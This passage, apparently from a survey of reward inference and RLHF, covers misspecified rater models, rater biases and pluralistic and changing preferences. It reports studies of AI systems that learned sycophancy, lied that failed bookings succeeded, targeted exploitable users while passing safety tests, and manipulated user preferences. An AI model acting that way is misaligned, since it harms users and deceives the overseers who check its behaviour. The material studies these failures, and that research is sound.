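Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they began with a negative result. They measured the error in the human model by the KL divergence between a person's real policy and the assumed one. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any set of recorded actions, a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. This person's action probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions recorded. They consider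 such a person unlikely to exist.

They then ruled out such cases by assuming that each action's log-probability is strongly concave in the reward's parameters θ. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. With c as the minimum amount of curvature, the expected error satisfies

E‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the real and assumed policies)

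so improving the human model lowers the limit on the error in proportion. For a person with discount factor γ and an observer who assumes γ′, the divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A small error in the discount factor should therefore do only limited harm. The limit can be very loose, though. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it comes to 500, which is too large to be informative.

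The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which excludes the mouse's maze, where many rewards fit equally well. They also measure squared distance, under which preferences of 0.02 and −0.02 are almost identical. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards fit equally well in most real problems, and that two rewards can be close in squared distance but rank policies in opposite orders. They add that Hong and colleagues leave open whether the concavity condition usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

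Hong and colleagues' experiments support the hopeful view in small problems. In simulated mazes, they made the demonstrator short-sighted or overconfident about controlling its movements, and the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the one their model assumed. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played. But the only unknown in each experiment was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward model has billions of parameters, so many more wrong rewards can fit its data.

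### Why the noise level matters in RLHF

A wrong noise level is harmless when only the ranking of policies matters. But RLHF also uses the size of the reward, because training weighs the reward against a penalty for departing from the reference model.

Suppose response A beats response B in 75% of comparisons, or odds of 3 to 1. With the usual assumption that σ = 1, the inferred reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the raters' true σ is 2, the gap must be 2 ln 3 to produce the same win rate. The penalised optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). With β = 1, the developer's model therefore multiplies the odds by 3, whereas the raters' true reward gap would multiply them by 9.

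| True noise σ | True gap behind a 75% win rate | Correct multiplier for the odds (β = 1) | Correct share of A, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 1 (assumed) | 1.10 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.20 | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 3.30 | 27 | 96% |

Developers can correct a uniform error without knowing about it. The outcome depends only on the ratio of σ to β, so developers who try several values of β and keep the one that works best also make up for a wrong σ.

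This stops working when the noise varies from one kind of question to another. Suppose that correct spelling and a correct medical claim are each worth 1.1 to raters, but σ is 0.5 for spelling, which is easy to judge, and 2 for medicine. Raters will pick the better response 90% of the time for spelling and 63% of the time for medicine. A developer who assumes σ = 1 for both infers that they are worth 2.2 and 0.55. With β = 1, training then multiplies the odds of correct spelling by 9 and those of the correct medical claim by only 1.7, and no single β can fix both. An error in σ also matters when developers add the reward model's score to another score, because it changes how much each one counts.

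### How often raters agree

Agreement rates seem like a natural way to measure the noise. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. When Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons of a chatbot's responses in 2022, the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

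If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge, and each rater independently picked the better one with probability p, two raters would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6% would then imply that p is about 84%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.6. But raters would agree about equally often if 45% of the pairs were obvious to all of them and they guessed on the rest. The reward gaps would be enormous for the obvious pairs and zero for the others. We therefore can't infer the noise level from an average agreement rate. The rate also doesn't measure accuracy, because raters who share a bias will agree. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what raters value.

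### Length, confidence and flattery

Random errors average out over many comparisons, but a bias that raters share becomes part of the reward. The clearest example is length. In 2024 the researchers who run Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers, added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model behind its rankings. Length had by far the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in relative length raised the log-odds of winning by about 0.25, so the longer of two otherwise equal answers would win about 56% of the time. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more thorough in ways the model doesn't capture.

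A small bias like this matters because training can keep exploiting it. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a score based only on response length and got most of the improvement that RLHF had produced in their tests.

Tom Hosking and colleagues (2023) found that crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in a language model's responses when the writing was assertive. They told models to write in a more or less assertive style, asked the crowdworkers to mark errors, and compared their marks with the researchers' own careful annotations. Asking raters specifically about accuracy therefore doesn't remove the influence of tone.

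Flattery has received the most attention. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, in five AI assistants. They had a language model label the features of each response in 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response people preferred. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

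They also tested responses to common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a well-written sycophantic response above a plain correction 95% of the time. A truthful response that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic one, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic one still scored higher about 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the sycophantic response in a substantial minority of cases. Persuasive writing was part of the reason, so the experiment doesn't measure only a preference for agreement.

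A much larger case followed in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this reward weakened the influence of the main one. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's diagnosis is not a controlled experiment, but it fits Sharma's findings. A click right after an answer records whether the user liked it, and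 people can like an answer that is bad for them.

The checks before the launch had the same weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the education site deeplearning.ai, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", though nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version anyway because users in a trial had reacted favourably. If users' immediate approval is biased towards flattery, a trial that measures that approval will not reveal the problem.

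### Cycles and context

Other departures can't be described as a bias towards some feature, because they leave no consistent ranking. In a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky, people chose between pairs of gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Many participants ignored the difference in probability and took the larger prize when two gambles were close, but took the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart. This produced cycles like the one that Bradley–Terry cannot fit. But Tversky had selected eight people from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to the pattern, and later researchers have argued that real cycles are rare once an analysis allows preferences to vary from trial to trial.

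A similar cycle could easily arise when raters compare long answers. They might overlook small differences in accuracy and choose by style, but notice large ones. Ranking several answers at once, as InstructGPT's contractors did, would hide the cycle.

Raters' choices also depend on how they think their answers will be used. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. This behaviour is sensible, but a developer who treats such an answer as a plain report of preference will misread it.

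### Modelling the errors

If developers know how people go wrong, they can put the error into the choice model. In 2016 Owain Evans and colleagues did this for hyperbolic discounting. In one of their examples, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. An observer who assumes consistent planning has to conclude that the person preferred doughnuts. A model with hyperbolic discounting can explain the same walk by a person who preferred the café but gave in to temptation when the doughnut shop was near.

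Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested many such errors in simulation. They altered one part of Bellman's equation at a time to produce short-sighted, optimistic or loss-averse agents, among others, and inferred each agent's reward from its behaviour. In 20 random environments, assuming softmax for a systematically biased agent could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted agent may go for a small reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An observer who assumes softmax concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

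The observer did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, often even when it got the strength of the bias wrong. Irrational behaviour could also reveal more than rational behaviour if the observer modelled it correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who might care a little or a lot about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in the same way however much it cared about speed, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about its preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake when it cared enough about speed, which made its preferences easy to infer.

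The same principle applies to raters. If they never made a mistake, every comparison would show which response was better but not by how much. Bradley–Terry can estimate how much better one response is only because raters sometimes choose the worse one. Errors are useful only if the observer knows what produces them, and Chan and colleagues knew exactly because they had programmed the agents.

### Learning the errors, or assuming less

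Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from demonstrations on many similar tasks, but this gained little over assuming softmax. Chan and colleagues report that Shah's team attributed this to the neural network they used to imitate planning, which was less reliable than exact planning. Hong and colleagues conclude more broadly that biases are difficult to learn without some prior knowledge of them.

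A more recent method learns how far ahead people look. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their model contains several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, and a separate network sets the mix of policies for each situation. In new situations, the model predicted people's next action correctly 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method. On the highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

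The inferred reward changed much less than the predictions. Its correlation with the standard method's reward was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. A model that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted them better still, at 68.9% and 79.4%. The study is therefore good evidence that foresight varies from moment to moment, but weak evidence that modelling this variation makes the inferred reward more accurate.

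Another option is to assume less about the errors. Kim and colleagues keep every reward consistent with a stated limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. They construct cases in which a Bradley–Terry estimator's error stays fixed while their method's error can become arbitrarily small. However, someone must supply limits that are tight enough to be useful but never exclude the true reward.

### Training raters to fit the model

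Developers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with a simple delivery game in which participants learned what each object was worth and then compared pairs of routes. The researchers tried several ways to get some participants to judge by summed reward and others by regret.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
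|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant total beside each route | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach them in one game, test them in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Significant but small | Small, not significant |

Participants may have failed to carry regret over to a second game because they were tired, since they reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because people's untrained choices already fitted regret fairly well.

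The data are sensitive to the wording of the question, a detail developers may not think about. People chose differently when asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to make people judge by expected outcomes instead made them judge significantly more by regret.

When people's choices followed the assumed model more closely, the rewards inferred from them were usually better, but not always. People trained to calculate summed reward followed the summed-reward model closely, yet the rewards inferred from their choices performed worse than those inferred from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to an identification problem with summed reward.

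The researchers could compare the inferred reward with the true one because they had told participants what everything in the game was worth. Nobody has a record of what real raters value in an essay or a piece of medical advice, so if training makes their choices fit Bradley–Terry better, developers can't easily tell whether the raters have learned to express their own values more clearly or have adopted their trainer's.

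## Is there one stable objective behind the data?

Harold Zurcher was one man doing one job, so Rust could reasonably look for a single objective behind his decisions. A reward model usually learns from many people. Some of them may still be finding out what they like, and the system trained on their choices may change what they like.

### Many raters, one score

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B by 1 unit, and the other 40% prefer B by 4 units. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. But if every rater votes for the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

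The votes would be the same if the majority preferred A by 4 units of utility and the minority preferred the other response by 1, and A would then be better by 2 on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method can always rank responses by average utility from such votes, no matter how many votes it has.

Noisy raters reveal a little more about the size of their preferences. If each rater chooses by softmax with σ = 1, a majority rater picks A 73% of the time and a minority rater only 2% of the time. A then wins 45% of comparisons overall, and the fit correctly puts B ahead, by 0.22. But a rater can at most pick B every time, so if the minority preferred B by 40 units, B's true average lead would be 15.4 and its fitted lead would rise only to 0.25. The error comes from mixing raters with different utility functions.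 *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that noisy comparisons do recover the size of preferences when everyone shares one utility function.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from customers' comparisons of its answers. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give that information a lower score, which helps most users slightly but hurts poorer ones badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues call a customer's income hidden context because it affects the customer's choice but is not an input to the reward model.

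They also show that if raters compare every pair of responses equally often, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others. This is the Borda count, a long-established voting rule. The ranking follows because the best fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and a higher score always means more predicted wins.

Under this rule, the ranking of A and B can depend on a third response. For example, we could add a response C that everyone considers worse than B. The majority rank the three A, B, C, and the minority rank them B, C, A.

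| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although A still beats each of the others head to head and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda. B also has the higher average in the original example, but this is a coincidence, because the table doesn't depend on how strong the preferences are. The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win.

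Pooling does less harm when people disagree about every response to the same degree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the disagreement about each response independently follows the same well-behaved distribution, the fit ranks responses by their average utility. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because users disagree about it far more than about most advice.

### Keeping the disagreement

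Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested this on comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which raters were told to pick the more helpful response half the time and the less harmful one the other half. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction the rater had been given. The researchers measured how often each kind of reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to make chatbots misbehave.

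| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom 1% of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the researchers used its low end, which penalises responses that do well by one standard and badly by the other. That caution suits jailbreaks, but it would also penalise mentioning the Pell Grant, since users disagree about that too.

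A distribution also raises a new identification problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers models that give each response a mean score and a standard deviation. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale of either. The paper proves that two extra yes-or-no labels per response are enough to determine both, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose a response is at least acceptable if it scores above 0 and good if it scores above 1. If it has an 84% chance of being at least acceptable and a 50% chance of being good, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the first figure is 69%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

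In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model with these labels reached 80.4% accuracy on a standard benchmark, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry and 73.2% for the same kind of model without labels. On a second benchmark it scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. A language model produced the labels, so part of the gain may reflect that model's judgement of quality rather than a better account of human disagreement.

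Developers who know which rater made each choice can fit a separate reward for each rater. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) treats each rater's reward as a weighted sum of a few basis rewards that all raters share, then uses the personal reward models as potential jurors. This is Abbeel and Ng's formula with learned features and separate weights for each rater. *PrefMoE* (2026) divides one reward model into specialised parts and learns which part should handle which comparison. It did about as well as an undivided model with 10 raters and much better with 100, because the undivided model got worse as raters with conflicting standards joined.

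Many datasets don't record who chose what. *Distortion of AI Alignment* describes sorting raters into groups as hopeless if they are anonymous and may each supply only one comparison. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) instead learns the main directions in which an anonymous crowd's preferences differ, which is a less ambitious goal.

Even complete records wouldn't show how to combine different people's preferences. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility or some robust compromise. An average requires a common unit of utility, which choices can't provide. A rater who picks A 88% of the time may prefer it by 2 units with noise scale σ = 1 or by 4 units with σ = 2, and the second interpretation gives this rater's preference twice the weight in the average. Fang and colleagues'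 thresholds would supply a common unit only if "good" meant the same to everyone.

### People who are still learning

Someone new to a city tries restaurants partly to find out which ones they like, so their early choices are a poor guide to their tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from such choices. In their model, a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees its reward. A predictor sees only the actions and guesses the reward function at every step.

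They first assume only that the learner does well in the long run. The learner's regret after T rounds is

Σ [ R(a*) − R(aₜ) ]

where a* is the best action and aₜ is the one chosen in round t. A "no-regret" learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then use a very simple rule, which is to guess that the learner's last action is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Acting on that guess means copying the learner one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this costs at most 1 more in total than the learner's own regret, so the predictor finds the best action about as quickly as the learner does.

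A predictor can't recover the sizes of the rewards from the learner's choices. Suppose there are two restaurants and the learner always goes to the first. The restaurants may be worth 1 and 0, or ½ each, and the learner has no regret and behaves identically in both cases. These two reward functions are about 0.71 apart in Euclidean distance, so any guess is at least 0.35 away from one of them. After 1,000 dinners, the predictor's total error must be at least 350 under one of the two, and it keeps growing at that rate however much data the predictor has and whatever algorithm it uses.

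The proof uses a learner who never tries the second restaurant and has no regret only because the first happened to be at least as good. Someone who had to learn which was better would try both, and how quickly they gave up on the worse one might indicate how much worse it was. The result therefore rules out a guarantee for all no-regret learners, but an observer who knew how a particular person learns might do better.

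Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other learner chooses by softmax, using reward estimates that become accurate over time. The predictor infers the differences between rewards from how often the learner has chosen each option so far, using Hotz and Miller's log-odds formula. Suppose σ = 1 and the first restaurant is better by 1. The learner picks at random for the first 100 dinners and then goes to the better restaurant 73% of the time. The predictor infers a difference of about 0.88 after 1,000 dinners and about 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average error shrinks towards zero in this way once the learner has tried every option.

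The predictor requires σ and the sum of the rewards. When there are several states, it recovers the action values Q instead of the rewards, and it requires the sum of those values in each state. These sums correspond to the free numbers, one per state, that Cao and colleagues showed cannot be recovered from softmax behaviour.

The guarantee also weakens when the learner rarely picks some action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can match the softmax policy implied by the true rewards with a total error that grows only as √T and doesn't depend on how rare the rarest action is. They have not proved this for one state or for several. They also warn that softmax noise is not a model of exploration. If someone tries an unfamiliar restaurant out of curiosity, the visit counts under the formula as evidence that they like it.

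### Preferences that the system changes

The diner's knowledge changes while their tastes stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets tastes change too. It adds the person's state of mind, θ, to the Markov decision process. The reward becomes R_θ, and the dynamics become p(s',θ'|s,θ,a), so the system's actions can change the standard the person uses to judge them.

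In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates later ones at +100. If the system keeps showing them and adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, zero after two and positive from the third. With any horizon longer than two steps, its best policy is therefore to make Bob a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible reward functions. If the changed person can give higher average ratings in the long run than the unchanged one, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile for the system.

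Shortening the system's horizon does not solve the problem. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now and erodes their trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight ways to decide whose ratings should count.

| Ratings that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Rewards converting him |
| Bob's at the end | Rewards converting him even with a horizon of one step |
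| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a believer, keeps him one |
| Those he would have had without the system | Gives up on helping him improve on that path |
| Bob's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Bob's at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait |
| Those of one "correct" Bob | Somebody has to choose which Bob that is |
| Every possible Bob must do at least as well as without the system | In this example, permits only doing nothing |

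They suggest that standard RLHF for language models resembles the second row, because raters judge a response after it has affected them.

Respecting a person's original wishes can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he hates it.

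The ratings alone don't determine which influence is acceptable. The same ratings could describe Bob taking piano lessons, which he dreads at first and later loves, and most people would then want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find harmful influence without anyone intending it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play users who gave a thumbs up or down. They trained the model towards the conversations users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with new conversations. Within a few rounds, the model learned to:

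- encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs
- claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, which users couldn't see
- leave out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something risky
- agree with users' political views, however extreme

At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations exploitable. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

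Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data had little effect even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the model began talking users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users and chose settings where they expected trouble, so the experiment can't show how common such behaviour would be. It does show that a small minority of exploitable users is enough to produce it. The closest case outside a simulation is the GPT-4o update of 2025, which added a reward based on real users' clicks, though OpenAI described general flattery, not targeting of exploitable users.

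These results also complicate the remedies for pooled raters. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among raters. Personalisation gives it information about the person whose approval it is trained to win. Williams and colleagues point out that a model tailored to one user's harmful wishes can look just like a model with a hidden backdoor.

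### Are preferences the right target?

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. If so, we can't tell from users' satisfaction whether a system served their preferences or shaped them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest case against treating preferences as the target. A preference records that someone would take A over B, but not why. People construct preferences from values and reasons, so a system that learns only the preferences can't reliably predict what they would endorse in a new situation. Some choices may have no answer to learn. Someone deciding between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may not prefer either one to the other, without being indifferent between them, but scoring both on a single scale forces a ranking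 or a tie. Preferences also change with time, context and company, so it is unclear which ones a system should satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, leaves hard choices to the user, doesn't manipulate them and refuses to help them hurt others. They argue that RLHF already does part of this, because developers who ask raters which response is more truthful are asking them to apply a standard, not to say what they would enjoy. This changes how to treat disagreement. If raters split 60–40 over which of two answers is true, developers should check the facts, whereas a compromise may be appropriate when the split is over which of two jokes is funnier.

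*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) extends the objection to any fixed statement of values, including written principles. For instance, developers might define consent as explicit approval and then deploy an assistant that gains users' approval by cultivating their trust. The assistant would satisfy the definition while undermining its purpose. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor.

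Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly concede that people do trade quality against cost in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, and that a single score can represent that trade-off well. They also concede that where people are merely misinformed, a system could aim for what those people would want if they knew more.

There is also a formal argument for combining preferences, from the economist John Harsanyi in 1955. Suppose every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of expected utility, everyone shares the same beliefs, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

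U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the claim that rational agents must obey those axioms. Anyone who accepts it still has to choose the weights, because people's choices can't determine them, just as the raters' choices can't when σ is unknown.

A more practical reason to keep preferences is that replacing them lets someone else decide what is good for the user. If developers decide alone what a good assistant does, users lose some protection against the developers' own views. If developers ask the public, they again have to combine judgements from people who disagree. Role-based standards therefore improve the question developers ask raters, but they still have to infer an objective from the answers.

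Standards help in cases like Bob's, where his ratings at different times contradict each other. A rule against manipulation would protect him without forbidding the piano lessons. None of the eight objectives can do this if the ratings are the same in both cases. But somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation, and Bob's ratings don't determine the answer.

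## What changes when a language model supplies the preferences?

Developers who want to apply a standard, such as a rule against manipulating users, can write it down and ask a language model to judge responses by it. This is AI feedback. The best-known version comes from Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who described it in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model to judge harmlessness, guided by a "constitution" of 16 short written principles. Each comparison took four steps:

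1. The assistant in training wrote two responses to a prompt.
2. A program showed a rater model the conversation, the two responses (labelled A and B) and one principle picked at random, and asked which response fitted the principle better.
3. The program read the probabilities that the rater gave to the tokens "A" and "B", and rescaled them to add up to 1.
4. Bai and colleagues fitted a reward model to these probabilities and trained the assistant on it, as in RLHF.

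Developers still use AI feedback. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its current constitution, a much longer document, to produce training data that includes rankings of possible responses. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that its Kimi K2 model compares pairs of its own responses against written rubrics for tasks where no program can check the answer.

A rater model's probability of preferring A to B carries more information than a single pick. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% probability for A implies a reward gap of about 1 from that comparison alone, whereas a single pick of A is best fit by an infinite gap.

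Much of this advantage disappears when the rater writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually settles the answer before the verdict, so the probability of "A" is close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This capped the reward gap that any comparison could imply at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the developers partly decided how strong the rater's preferences would look.

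### An assumption that becomes exactly true

Economists assumed softmax choice for convenience, and nobody knows whether human raters follow it. A language model does, because software picks each token with a probability proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ). The logit uᵢ is a score that the network computes for token i, and τ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that this is McFadden's logit model, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the noise scale σ.

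Rust needed thousands of decisions to estimate Zurcher's costs, and he could only guess what the shocks were. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a single run of the network reveals every logit. The noise is also known to come from a random number generator, not from unseen reasons or misjudgement, and it vanishes as the temperature approaches zero.

The formula is no longer exact if the software first discards unlikely tokens, which is a common setting. It also applies to only one token at a time. If the rater reasons before answering, its overall probability of picking A is an average over all the reasoning it might have written. An observer can't read that average from a single run of the network and has to estimate it by sampling many verdicts, as with a person.

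A more serious limitation is that the formula describes choices between tokens, not between the things the tokens stand for. A network that favours "A" whatever the question obeys it perfectly. To interpret logits as preferences, Buchanan and Foster have to assume that

uᵢ = κVᵢ + ζ

where Vᵢ is the value of option i, κ is the same for every question, and ζ is the same for every token within a question. This assumption can fail, and most of their tests look for ways in which it does.

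### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and reply with a single letter. Seven were open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These five models' logits are hidden, so Buchanan and Foster mostly relied on repeated samples for them. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation, from 10% to 55%.

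Each of the six tests has a score from 0 to 1. The table shows how the twelve models' scores were spread.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the labels offered | 0.758 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Label invariance | Splits evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000 | 0.01 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
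| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 | 0.99 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C is added | 0.122 | 0.54 | 0.920 |

A label score of 0.01 means that one of two identical portfolios gets about 99.5% of the probability because of its letter or position. Buchanan and Foster therefore showed each pair in both orders and averaged out this effect before calculating the last four scores. The near-perfect transitivity thus applies to the corrected choices, not to the answers a user would get from asking once.

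A score of 0.54 for independence corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and the lowest score corresponds to a factor of about 15. The odds change because adding a third portfolio changes the prompt, so the network computes new logits for the first two. This differs from McFadden's example of red and blue buses, where the mistake was to assume independent shocks, because a language model's sampling noise is independent across options.

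The figures in Buchanan and Foster's appendix don't support their main-text claim that the position effect matters only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence. They counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same position in both orders, which means that position decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of choices when a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when the portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility. The effect would also matter for AI feedback, since two responses sampled from one assistant are often close in quality.

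The researchers then estimated each model's attitude to risk, using the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ here is the standard deviation of the return, both in percent, and β measures risk aversion. All twelve estimates of β were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The second is better for any β below about 0.0056, so Qwen's estimated utility favours the risky portfolio and Ministral's the safe one.

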